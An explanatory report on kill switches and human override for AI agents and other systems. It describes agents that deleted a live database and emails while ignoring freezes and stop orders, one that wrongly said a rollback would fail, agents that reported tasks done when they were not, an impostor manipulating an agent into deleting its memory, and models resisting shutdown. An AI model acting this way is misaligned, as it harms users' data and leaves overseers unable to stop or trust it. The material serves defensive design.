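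The attack triggered an emergency shutdown, though the intruders could have left the plant without a working one. CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes the explanation from FireEye, the security firm whose Mandiant team investigated. A check between the controllers' redundant processors found that their application code did not match properly. The controllers then started a safe shutdown, which prompted the owner to investigate. The plant was shut for several days, according to *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), an advisory by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the Department of Energy.

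The check could work without recognising an attack, because a failed comparison was enough to stop the plant. But luck played a part. The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in Triton, and ITPro's *TRITON malware threatens industrial machinery with physical damage* reports that FireEye believes, with moderate confidence, that the attackers shut the plant down by accident. If they had made the same error-free change to every processor, comparing the processors might not have revealed it. This kind of redundancy protects well against random faults but much less well against someone who can alter every copy.

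A kill switch is an attractive target because the plant runs normally without it. Disabling it may cause no visible harm until something else goes wrong and the plant fails to stop automatically. An attacker may also want to cause a shutdown, which is easier when a system stops whenever a check fails. For a plant, losing several days of production is far better than an explosion, but a hospital might not accept the same rule for a system that keeps patients alive.

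The FBI recommends keeping safety controllers in locked cabinets on an isolated network. Many controllers have a physical key switch that must be in a certain position to permit reprogramming, and operators should see an alarm whenever the switch is in that position. Information for other systems should leave through a one-way gateway, so that nothing can come back.

An AI company that already keeps the stopping rule out of the agent's reach could also keep it from everyday administrators, and alert a second team whenever someone opens the rule for changes. The company should also protect its incident plans, because after the August attack, the intruders returned to one of the plant's file servers to collect information about how the plant had responded.

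### Agreement among many computers

If a reactor's two trains reach different decisions, a lamp in the control room flashes, but either train can still open its own breaker. Computers that run one service together sometimes need to reach the same decision. If half of them treat a batch of payments as cancelled while the other half keep sending it, the company's records will be wrong whichever half was right.

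Suppose three controllers vote on whether to stop the wholesale company's agents, and one controller may be faulty. A faulty controller might stay silent, so the others must act on two votes rather than wait for a third. It might also send different messages to different machines.

Suppose controller A votes to stop, controller B votes to continue, and the messages between them are delayed. The faulty controller, C, sends "stop" to A and "continue" to B. A now has two votes for stopping and B has two for continuing, so the two working controllers carry out opposite decisions.

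A fourth controller prevents this. Each controller now waits for three matching votes, and any two groups of three have at least two members in common. Only one of those can be faulty. The other is working, and a working controller doesn't vote both ways, so the two groups can't reach opposite decisions. For n machines, of which f may be faulty, the general calculation is:

```
votes that a machine can wait for:         n - f
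members that two such groups share:        at least n - 2f
to include at least one working machine:   n - 2f >= f + 1
therefore:                                 n >= 3f + 1
```

Tolerating f faulty machines takes 3f + 1 machines in total, so tolerating two takes seven and tolerating three takes ten. This applies in the standard setting, where faulty machines may send false messages and nobody knows how long a message will take. If faulty machines only fall silent, 2f + 1 are enough. Some designs that combine digital signatures with a known time limit for messages also need fewer than 3f + 1. None of these formulas helps if all four controllers run the same software with the same bug, because all four are then faulty.

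Requiring three votes can prevent a stop when the network splits. Suppose two controllers are in Dublin and two in Frankfurt, and the connection between the cities fails. Neither pair can collect three votes, so neither can order a stop. If the split leaves three controllers on one side, they can order a stop, but agents on the other side won't receive the order. The controllers in Dublin also can't distinguish a broken cable from a crashed computer in Frankfurt.

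A rule designed to prevent contradictory orders can prevent a necessary stop. Designers can avoid this by requiring permission to continue instead of agreement to stop.

### Short leases

A *lease* is a short permission to run that a machine must keep renewing, much like an expiring credential or a licence for an AI chip. A software lease can last seconds:

```
every 3 seconds:
    sent_at = local timer
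    ask for a new lease
    if permission arrives:
        lease_end = sent_at + 10

before each new action:
    if local timer >= lease_end:
        refuse the action
```

The controllers stop the machines, connected or not, by refusing to renew their leases. Each machine requests a renewal every three seconds, so it can lose two requests in a row and keep running if the third succeeds before the lease ends.

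The machine counts the ten seconds from when it sent the request. If it counted from when the permission arrived, a permission delayed for a minute by a slow network would still be valid for another ten seconds. A timer that runs 1% slow takes 10 / 0.99, or about 10.1, real seconds to count to ten. If the timer is never slower than that, the controllers know that the machine will start no new work more than about 10.1 seconds after they last gave permission, even if they can't reach it. After that time, they can safely give its work to another machine, as long as nothing it started earlier is still running.

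The guarantee covers only new work, so a payment already sent may still go through. A program could also check its lease, freeze for half a minute and then act. A compromised machine could ignore its lease. For actions that matter, the bank or other outside service should check the lease as well.

With leases, if the company had only one controller and it crashed, every machine would stop within seconds. The company could instead use three controllers and require permission from two. The machines would then keep running if one controller crashed, and one compromised controller could not keep them running alone. A faulty controller might still renew the leases of some machines and not others when the other two disagreed, so this simpler scheme is suitable only if the system can run safely with some machines stopped.

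### One person to stop, several to restart

The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose three employees watch a system and each has a 90% chance of noticing a problem and ordering a stop. If one order is enough, they miss 0.1% of problems. If two must agree, they miss 2.8%, and the harm continues while the first person looks for another who agrees.

Restarting a system is usually less urgent than stopping it, and a mistaken restart lets the harm resume, so it makes sense to let one person stop the system but require several to approve a restart. The wholesale company could let any accountant stop its agent but require both an engineer and the finance director to approve the restart.

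Human failures can also have a common cause. Each rider on the escalator near Boston may have expected someone else to press the stop button. Making one named person on each shift responsible for stopping the system would help more than giving ten more people permission to stop it.

When more than one person must approve a restart, each needs separate evidence. Salem's Unit 1 was running again within three days of the first failure because nobody had spotted that failure in the printout. A second person relying on the same account would have approved the restart too. The NRC later required each plant to have a programme for analysing unplanned shutdowns and deciding when a restart was safe.

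Dircks reports that Salem had to fit new latches before it could restart. The manufacturer tested them 25 times, and the plant tested them another ten times. The operators also had to train on a revised procedure. Only one of five sampled written tests listed all seven steps for a manual trip without error, so the NRC also asked the operators to practice in the control room.

Letting one person stop a system invites abuse when the stop does serious damage or somebody gains from it. An employee with a grievance could halt a hospital's scheduling system on a busy night. A thief with a single stolen password could threaten to stop an online shop every hour until the owner paid. Requiring several approvals to restart the system prolongs each malicious stop until enough approvers have answered.

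A company can limit the damage by letting one person stop a single agent but requiring two to stop the whole service, if it can tolerate the delay. It can also record who gave each order and have someone else review it within the hour. An employee who repeatedly stops a system without good reason should lose the power to do so, but a manager whose bonus depends on keeping the system running shouldn't make that decision alone. Nor should that manager choose the people who approve restarts. If they all report to the manager, the manager could order all of them to approve.

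## Human override: agents that did not stop when told

An employee's power to stop an agent does not help if the agent carries on after the order. In 2025 and 2026, at least two people told an agent to stop and it kept going. They had typed their orders into the same conversation they used for the agent's ordinary work. In a third case, an agent obeyed orders of this kind from a stranger.

### A code freeze with nothing behind it

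In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes software from a customer's description. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. During the freeze, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

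The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Lemkin's instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters, by SaaStr's count, but Replit had no setting that could enforce a freeze. The test and live versions of the app also shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised, so the agent had permission to delete the live records. Only the model's compliance with the instructions protected them. If the agent's credential had only allowed it to read that database, the database would have rejected any deletion command the model wrote.

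Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but he recovered the data manually. The Stack, a technology news site, notes that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. The agent also wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates an explanation of its behaviour the same way it generates any other answer, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

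Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live data, a better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. Separating the databases is probably the most useful change, since it protects the live data even if the agent ignores every instruction. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

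### An inbox and a Mac mini

Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment research at Meta, connected her email to an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program that links a language model to a user's files, messages and other tools. She had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it began rapidly deleting her emails. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote on 23 February 2026, in a post that PC Gamer reproduces. She had to run to her Mac mini, the small computer that hosted the agent (Fortune, 2026). According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she repeatedly told the agent to stop before she ended the program there.

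Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that hundreds were deleted.

Yue said that the agent had lost her instruction during *context compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the program replaces the older parts with a shorter version, which may leave out an instruction. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agents of Chaos* that OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information to a file before this happens. A safety instruction is then saved only if the model judges it important. OpenClaw also shows the model some files on every turn. Yue's instruction would have been safer in one of those, although the agent can edit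 them too.

Compaction explains why the agent didn't ask before deleting, but not why her later messages failed to stop it. The program may have held her messages back until the model finished a batch of deletions, or the model may have read them and continued. Ending the program on the Mac mini worked because it didn't depend on the model reading or obeying a message.

### Orders from an impostor

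For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues set up several OpenClaw agents and asked twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agents had email accounts and used Discord, a chat service. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris.

Another researcher kept asking Ash for private information about other users, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again. Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed, and refused again. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and conversation records. The researcher was also able to rename Ash and reassign administrative access. According to the paper's summary of the case,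 Ash also complied with an order to shut down, but a figure caption describes it only as preparing to do so.

Lemkin and Yue each had an agent that didn't stop, but here the shutdown order was part of the attack. If an agent obeys any plausible message, anyone who can write to it can shut it down. Another researcher persuaded Ash to follow rules in an online document that the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added a "security test day" to the document, and Ash emailed a second agent to try to make it shut down.

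Ash also could not stop itself. After a researcher pressed it to leave the chat server, it said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote to it. It had no function for ignoring messages, so Shapira and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed here.

### What a working override needs

A stop order should go through a channel outside the agent's conversation. The wholesale company could give its accountant a page on her phone for stopping the agent, connected to the separate program that controls the agent's access to the bank. The order would then take effect even if the model had lost its instructions or was in the middle of a long task.

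That program must also check who is giving the order. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent Discord ID into the agent's instructions, but they warn that this works on only one platform. It also leaves the check to the model. A login that conventional software verifies with a password and a second factor is harder to get past by persuasion. Logging in should still be quick, because an accountant who has to reset a forgotten password at three in the morning can't stop the agent when she needs to.

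Once the program accepts the order, it should revoke the agent's credentials, including any that the agent has created for itself. Yue could run to the computer that hosted her agent, but the accounts agent might be in a data centre in another country. If the bank rejects the agent's key, the agent can't make new payments, wherever it is running.

An agent may also have work scheduled to start later. By default, OpenClaw wakes its agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and it can run other tasks at set times in separate sessions. These features were unreliable during the two-week experiment, but an operator can't rely on them to fail. The override has to cancel scheduled tasks, queued messages, and any payments the bank has accepted but not yet made.

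The accountant then needs confirmation from a source other than the agent that the activity has ended. In several cases in *Agents of Chaos*, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. The agent Ash told a researcher that its record of him was gone, but his details were still in the current conversation. The stop page should show the bank's own list of recent payments and display "unconfirmed" until the bank replies.

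None of this helps if nobody thinks to use it. In the escalator accident near Boston, according to Perez, two riders were willing to help and briefly pulled at the trapped man, but neither pressed the stop button. The company could have each accountant practice stopping a test copy of the agent twice a year, from home and on her own phone, and could measure how long it took and whether any test payment went through.

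### What the vendors claim

MuleSoft and the security company CrowdStrike sell kill switches for AI agents. Their product descriptions are sales claims, not test results, but they show which of these requirements the products are intended to meet.

MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, a guide for customers, describes a stop that works outside the conversation. The agent reaches its language model through a gateway called a model proxy. When an operator quarantines the agent, the proxy refuses its requests. The proxy recognises the agent by a digital token that it has validated, so the agent would stay blocked even if its display name changed. A person has to review the flagged activity before anything stops. By default, the monitor waits an hour before it repeats an alert about the same agent and the same kind of problem, so a reviewer who dismisses the first alert too quickly may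 not get another during that hour.

MuleSoft claims in its announcement that a quarantine blocks the agent at every model proxy simultaneously. According to the customer guide, however, the quarantine works only at proxies that use the kill-switch policy, which the customer has to apply to each one. The agent could still reach models through any proxy the customer missed, much as one missed server left a gap at Knight Capital.

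MuleSoft also offers a soft stop that lets work in progress finish. The company says it records who ordered each stop and what the stop affected, and that a restored agent resumes exactly where it left off, with no need to repair data. That promise can only apply to the agent itself, not to actions it has already completed. MuleSoft advises customers to practice stopping and restoring an agent that isn't doing live work.

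CrowdStrike's switch acts on the machine where the agent runs. Security staff can end the agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the company's network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. This could also stop a script that the agent has already written, which blocking the model would not do. CrowdStrike (2026) stresses that the switch keeps "a human in control". The product is new, and at an earlier CrowdStrike conference, a company speaker told SiliconANGLE that CrowdStrike had no kill switch of the kind customers might expect.

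Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than identifying the right one in time and proving afterwards what it did.

Okta, which sells login and identity software, says its kill switch for AI agents never triggers automatically. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorisation server before the agent stops getting new tokens, the temporary credentials it works with. Someone doing this for the first time during an incident could easily miss one of the three.

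### Stopping an agent through the text it reads

Suppose a malicious agent is collecting personal data from a university's website. The university can't revoke the agent's credentials or end its process, because both belong to somebody else. But it controls the text on its pages, which the agent has to read. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a test of whether such text can make an agent stop.

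The test gives web-browsing agents 550 prompts that ask for something harmful, such as gathering personal data or scanning a site for security weaknesses. The prompts use ten known techniques for getting round a model's refusals. The text meant to stop the agent appears on the second web page it visits. Lee and colleagues ran each of four main models (Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6) as a text-only agent, an agent that also sees images, and an agent whose operator has told it to ignore stopping text. They also tested a version of Qwen3.5 whose safety training someone had removed.

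Some agents refuse a harmful task before they reach the text, and the main score leaves those runs out. If 40 of 100 agents refused on their own and 30 of the other 60 stopped as soon as they met the text, the score would be 50%. Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of text, then repeated the test with GPT-5.2 on 250 harmless tasks:

| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted, average | Harmless tasks completed |
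|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| A direct command to the model | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A legal notice citing computer-crime laws | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| AutoGuard, which leads the model to judge its task illegitimate | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| A string of characters optimised on another model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The rates behind these averages varied widely. AutoGuard halted 98% of the harmful runs by Grok-4.3 when the agent could see images. Among agents whose operators had told them to ignore such text, AutoGuard halted only 16% and the direct command halted 8%. Averaged across all four texts, the halt rate was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma4. For the model without safety training, the legal notice halted only 0.16% of runs, while AutoGuard halted 39%.

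The results for harmless tasks are worse. A direct command stops almost any agent that reads it, so a site that used one would also stop customers' shopping assistants and screen-reading tools built on similar agents. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only on sensitive pages, such as payment forms. AutoGuard stops fewer harmless tasks, but it still cuts their completion rate from 79% to 22%.

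Agents would probably stop less often on real websites than in this test, which made sure that every agent that got that far saw the text. A real agent might never open the right page, or its software might strip the text out. Lee and colleagues also ran each combination only once, tested only web agents, and measured whether an agent stopped, not whether it had done harm.

Text of this kind also exploits a weakness that developers are trying to remove. A model that obeys a command on a web page will probably obey one hidden in a forged invoice. If developers teach models to ignore instructions from strangers, the stopping text may lose its effect. A website can stop an agent more dependably, for example by requiring a login or limiting how many records it sends each visitor. The text may help as an extra layer, but an agent's owner should never need to rely on it.

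### The Off-Switch Game

Researchers have also asked when an AI system would have a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, describes a machine whose only goal is to benefit a person, but which is unsure what would benefit her. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting her allow it or switch the machine off.

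Suppose the machine estimates a 0.6 probability that an action is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If she judges perfectly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one. If she errs 10% of the time, she blocks a tenth of the good actions and allows a tenth of the bad ones:

```
act at once:                   0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 20              = -2
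switch off:                                                       0
defer to a perfect judge:      0.6 × 10                         =  6
defer to a judge who errs 10%: 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 - 0.4 × 0.1 × 20  =  4.6
```

Deferring is the best choice, even when the person judging is fallible. Her decision gives the machine information it lacks, so the machine has a reason to keep the off switch working. With these figures, deferring is better than switching off as long as she errs less than about 43% of the time.

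The argument fails when the machine is confident enough. Suppose it now estimates a 0.95 probability that the action is worth +10 and a 0.05 probability that it is worth −2:

```
act at once:                   0.95 × 10 - 0.05 × 2              = 9.4
defer to a perfect judge:      0.95 × 10                         = 9.5
defer to a judge who errs 10%: 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 - 0.05 × 0.1 × 2  = 8.54
```

Deferring to a perfect judge is still slightly better than acting, but deferring to the fallible judge is worse because she prevents very little harm and blocks a tenth of the useful actions. She would have to err no more than about 1% of the time to be worth consulting.

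The machine would carry on even if she ordered it to stop. She would give that order in 4.5% of cases because the action was bad (0.05 × 0.9) and in 9.5% because she had misjudged a good one (0.95 × 0.1). After the order, the machine would therefore estimate the chance that the action was bad at 4.5 / 14, or about 32%. It would still estimate the value of carrying on at about +6, compared with 0 for stopping.

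These probabilities are the machine's own estimates. If the first set of figures is correct instead, acting is worth −2, although the machine expects 9.4. The machine loses its reason to defer when it is confidently wrong, which is when people most need to stop it. The game also assumes that the person at the switch has the authority to use it, but Ash deferred to an impostor. Language models aren't built to do this calculation, so the game can't predict what a particular model will do. It does give operators a good reason not to let an agent decide whether to follow a stop order.

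### Learning from interruptions

A system that learns from experience might also learn from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) examines this problem in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually takes the actions that bring more reward more often.

In an invented version of one of their examples, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 4, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 10. Because of rain, someone interrupts the robot on 70% of its trips outside and makes it come back empty-handed, for a reward of 0. The robot's owners still want it to prefer the boxes outside and to come in only when they tell it to.

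Two common learning algorithms respond differently. Sarsa estimates the value of going outside from what the robot actually does next, including what people force it to do:

```
0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3
```

That is less than 4, so the robot learns to stay indoors to avoid interruptions. If people instead made it return to an easy job worth 15, it might learn to go outside in order to be interrupted. Q-learning estimates an action's value from the best action available next, whether or not the robot gets to take it. Its estimate for going outside therefore stays at 10 however often people interrupt, as long as the robot sometimes completes the trip and keeps trying all its options.

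Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under conditions of this kind. Sarsa is not, but it can be made so with a small change, in which it calculates with the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption. They also show that even an idealised learner, too powerful for any real computer to run, can be made safely interruptible in a broad class of predictable environments.

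The proof treats an interruption as a temporary change in which action the robot takes. If people also lower its reward when they interrupt it, even a robot using Q-learning can learn to avoid interruptions. Developers often train language models on the results of actions the model took, so the guarantee for Q-learning doesn't automatically apply to them. A training program that scores every interrupted task as a failure may teach the model to avoid whatever leads to interruptions, including honest reports of a problem. An engineer could leave interrupted tasks out of the training data, but then the training wouldn't discourage the behaviour that made someone step in.

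A model can also pick up ideas about shutdown from its training text, even if no one has ever interrupted it. In some experiments, language models have resisted shutdown when it would have kept them from finishing a task. Such tests can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, or whether a model has a lasting aim of staying on or is only putting one instruction above another. An override that works through credentials doesn't depend on which of these is true, as long as the agent can't get at the controls.

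### Slow, inattentive and trusting people

A common objection to human override is that people make poor safeguards, most simply because they are too slow. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a company founder posting as lifeof_jer described a coding agent that deleted his live database and its backups with a single command. By his account, which nobody else has confirmed, the deletion took nine seconds. Nobody could have read an alert, logged in and pressed a button in that time, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule would not have helped either.

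People also stop paying attention when almost every request is harmless. Suppose the wholesale company asks an accountant to approve all 40 payments an hour during an eight-hour night, and one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent. She would get 320 requests a night and see a fraudulent one about once a month. She would probably soon approve them without reading them, much as Citigroup's trader dismissed his warnings. If the company asked her only about payments to new bank accounts, perhaps four a night, she could phone the supplier about each one, and the same fraud would be one request in 125.

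The third weakness is that people may trust what the agent tells them. Lemkin at first believed the agent when it said he couldn't recover his data, but he told Fortune that he would now challenge a claim like that. A reviewer who sees only the agent's explanation can be misled in the same way, so she too needs the bank's list of payments.

The objection is therefore a strong argument against relying on a person to catch fast damage, but it doesn't justify removing people altogether. Automatic monitors miss things too. Axios reports that when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, the monitoring caught only eight of the attacks every time and missed half of them every time. People sometimes notice what a monitor has missed, as Yue did when she saw her emails disappearing, so they should be able to order a stop without waiting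 for an alarm.

An automatic stop should act before a person does when damage could happen faster than the person can respond and pausing does little harm. For example, a database could hold any command that would delete more than 100 records until somebody approved it, and a false alarm would delay the work by only a few minutes. The same rule would suit an email program asked to delete hundreds of messages. The hold has to come before the command runs, because undoing a completed action is harder and sometimes impossible. This gives a person time to look at the evidence and decide whether to release the command.

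If stopping an agent is dangerous and there is enough time to think, a person should decide before the software shuts it down. Suppose an agent that schedules hospital operations starts producing odd timetables for next week. An immediate shutdown could disrupt today's surgery, so the software could automatically block changes to next week's timetable and leave a manager to decide about the rest. If the agent began cancelling operations due within the hour, the manager might not answer in time, so the software should block the cancellations first and then call her.

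## Freezing a training run or a half-finished task without corrupting data

A stop order can arrive between two steps that must both be completed. Suppose the wholesale company's accounts agent has told the bank to pay an invoice but hasn't yet marked the invoice as paid. If the agent halts then, it will probably pay the invoice again after the restart. A graceful halt avoids such errors by stopping the system in a sequence that leaves its data and unfinished work consistent.

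### The sequence of a graceful halt

A program that receives a stop order and has time to obey it should do the following:

1. Refuse new work.
2. Finish or abandon each indivisible step, such as paying an invoice and recording the payment.
3. Save its state, including a list of the work it has not finished.
4. Release its locks, which keep other programs from changing the data it is using.
5. Confirm that it has stopped.

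A supervisor outside the program sets a deadline and terminates the program by force if it takes too long. The program should save its state before releasing its locks. Otherwise, another program could change the same records, and the saved state would be out of date from the start.

Unix and Linux have separate signals for requesting a shutdown and forcing one. A program that receives SIGTERM, the request, can run its own shutdown routine or ignore the signal. SIGKILL makes the operating system end the program at once, and the program can't prevent it.

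Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, sends both signals. After SIGTERM, the program stops accepting requests, finishes those in progress and closes its database connections, according to DevOpsCube's *Kubernetes Graceful Shutdown with SIGTERM & preStop Hooks*. If it is still running after a grace period, Kubernetes sends SIGKILL, much as a category 1 stop on a machine ends by cutting the power. Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices* gives the default grace period as 30 seconds. An operator can also add a "preStop hook", a command that runs before SIGTERM (Raveendran, 2024). The grace period includes the time this command takes, so a 25-second hook leaves the program only about five seconds of the default 30.

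If the accounts agent needed 45 seconds to finish an invoice, the default grace period would end before it was done. The company could extend the period, but a frozen program would also hold its locks for longer. Dividing the work into shorter steps is usually better.

### How a write-ahead log repairs a transfer

SIGKILL and power cuts skip the orderly shutdown steps, so a database has to keep its data correct without them. Suppose account A holds $100 and account B holds $50, and a bank moves $30 from A to B. If the computer stops after changing A's balance but before changing B's, A holds $70, B still holds $50, and $30 has disappeared.

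A *write-ahead log* lets the database repair this. Before it changes either balance, the database writes the planned changes to a separate file on disk. In simplified form:

```
transfer 71 begins
transfer 71: A was 100, becomes 70
transfer 71: B was 50, becomes 80
transfer 71 commits
```

After a crash, the database reads the log. If the last line is missing, it sets the balances back to 100 and 50. If the last line is there, it sets them to 70 and 80, whether or not those changes had reached the disk before the crash. The total is $150 either way. Because the log contains the balances and not an instruction to subtract 30, the database can safely restart the repair if a second crash interrupts it. The bank should wait until the last line is on disk before telling the customer that the transfer has gone through.

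### Saving several computers at once

Now suppose that A and B are on different computers and the $30 travels between them as a message. An operator who wants to freeze the system needs a saved copy of both. Blanton (2021), in *Global States*, a university lecture, points out that such a copy must be logically instantaneous, which is hard to achieve across machines without a perfect shared clock. If the two computers save at slightly different moments, the total can come out wrong:

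| What the copy records | A | B | In transit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A after sending, B before receipt | 70 | 50 | Not recorded | 120 |
| A before sending, B after receipt | 100 | 80 | Nothing | 180 |
| A after sending, B before receipt, and the message | 70 | 50 | 30 | 150 |

The copy that adds up to 180 records money arriving that, according to the same copy, A never sent. It breaks the rule, given in the course notes *Snapshots of Distributed Systems*, that a copy containing an event must also contain whatever led to that event. The copy that adds up to 120 obeys the rule but leaves out the message.

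Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), solved both problems with a special message called a marker. It works like this if B starts the snapshot while the money is on its way:

1. B records its balance of 50 and sends a marker to A.
2. A receives the marker, records its balance of 70 and sends a marker back, which travels behind the $30.
3. The $30 reaches B. Since B has recorded its own balance but hasn't yet received A's marker, it records the $30 as in transit.
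4. A's marker arrives, and the snapshot is complete at 70 + 50 + 30 = 150.

The marker also prevents the total of $180. If A records a balance of $100 and then sends the money, its marker travels ahead of the money, so B records $50 before the $30 arrives. This method works only if messages arrive in the order the computers sent them.

Agents that pass work to each other need the same care. If one agent reads invoices and another pays them, an operator who saves the two at different moments may lose an invoice or duplicate it. A simpler method is to stop the first agent, wait until the second has received everything, and then save both. But the wait gives a harmful agent more time to act, and with either method an agent under an attacker's control could record a false state.

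### What a training checkpoint holds

Developers train a language model in steps. In each step, thousands of GPUs (the chips that do the calculations) process a batch of text, exchange their results and adjust the model's weights. In ordinary synchronous training, no results are in transit once a step has ended, so a copy of the run at that point is consistent without any markers. This copy is a checkpoint, and it should contain four things:

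| Part of the checkpoint | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Weights | The run loses everything the model has learned |
| Optimiser state, mainly running averages of earlier adjustments | The first adjustments after the restart may be too large or too small |
| Random-number state | The program makes different random choices, so nobody can reproduce the run exactly |
| Position in the training data | The run repeats some text or skips it |

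A halt in the middle of a save could corrupt the only good checkpoint. The training program should therefore write each checkpoint to a new location and keep the previous one until it has verified the new one.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives measurements from a run in which 504 GPUs trained a model with 102 billion parameters between August and December 2025. Each checkpoint was about 1.3 terabytes. For most of the run, a save took an estimated 18 seconds.

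### How often to save

Frequent saves take time away from training, while rare ones mean that a failure destroys more work. Let S be the time a save takes, M the average time between failures and T the time between saves. A failure comes halfway between two saves on average, so:

```
share of time lost = S / T + T / (2 × M)
smallest when      T = √(2 × S × M)
```

The second line is Young's formula, which gives the best interval between saves. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs is an older example. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 186 minutes. If each save took one minute, an assumed figure, the best interval would be √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. An unannounced halt would then destroy about ten minutes of work on average, and the run would lose roughly 10% of its time to saves and repeated work. Saving every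 hour would raise that to 18%, and saving every five minutes to 21%.

The run that Lablup measured used far fewer GPUs and failed only once every 56.2 hours. The formula gave a save interval of 45 minutes, but for most of the run the team saved every 133.5 minutes. They probably lost less than one percentage point of training time as a result. Across 23 abnormal endings, the run lost an average of 0.98 hours of work each time, and reloading the data took about another half hour.

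When operators ended a run soon after a save, they lost only three to six minutes of training, while unexpected failures late in the interval between saves destroyed two to three hours. If the reason for a stop is not urgent, a kill switch can therefore let the current step finish and save a checkpoint first. If it is urgent, the developer loses at most the work since the last save, plus the time to restart. Frequent checkpoints also reduce the work lost to a needless stop, so stopping makes sense at a lower probability of harm.

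Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a Meta run of that size fails every 18 minutes. Restarting everything takes up to ten minutes, so only 44% of the time is spent training. Their solution divides the GPUs into replicas, groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops, and it then copies the current state from the healthy ones. This shortened the stall to three minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

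A kill switch has to stop every replica, so no healthy one is left to copy from and the run has to resume from a checkpoint on disk. *PHOENIX* (2026) cites the Meta paper for the usual checkpoint interval at this scale, 100 steps of about 20 seconds each, or 33 minutes. An unannounced stop would lose about 17 minutes of work on average, or nearly 28,000 hours of GPU time. A stop that let the current step finish and saved a checkpoint first would lose very little.

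### A flight without a hotel

A training run can go back to a checkpoint because nearly everything it has changed is inside its own computers, but an agent that deals with other companies can't. Suppose the wholesale company has another agent that books business trips, and the kill switch halts it after sending a flight booking but before booking the hotel.

If the halt came before the airline replied, the company may not know whether the booking failed, succeeded or is still in progress. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a timeout does not show which of these is true. If the agent starts again, it may buy a second ticket.

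A *request identifier* (often called an idempotency key) prevents duplicates. The agent gives the booking a unique number, saves it to disk and then sends it with the request. If the airline receives the same number again, it returns the result of the first request instead of making another booking. The agent has to save the number first, for the same reason that a database writes its log first, because otherwise the agent might create a new number after the restart.

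This works only if the airline supports such identifiers, and many services forget them after a while, so a later retry could buy a second ticket. Looking up the booking may not settle the matter either, because "not found" may mean that the airline's records are slow to update or that the first request is still on its way. The agent can safely try again only if the airline guarantees that every request succeeds or fails within a set time, and that time has passed. Without such a guarantee, a person should phone the airline.

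Zhu and colleagues tested how well two language models handled simulated cases of this kind while a separate program blocked unsafe actions. The models reached a confirmed completion in 9 of 58 trials when they had only the evidence, and in 30 when a planning program also recommended the next action. In a separate set of 37 cases, the planner alone completed 28, even though it had a complete list of the possible outcomes of each request, which a real company wouldn't have. Simpler rules also completed 28.

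### Both bookings or neither

*Two-phase commit* is a way to get both bookings or neither. In the first phase, a coordinating program asks the airline and the hotel to hold a reservation and promise to complete it on request. In the second phase, the program tells both to complete their reservations if both agreed, or to cancel if either refused or didn't answer.

Both companies have to support the procedure, and ordinary web services and mail servers don't. If a kill switch halts the coordinator after both companies have promised, they have to keep the seat and the room reserved until somebody tells them what to do. The coordinator should therefore record its decision in a log that a replacement program can read.

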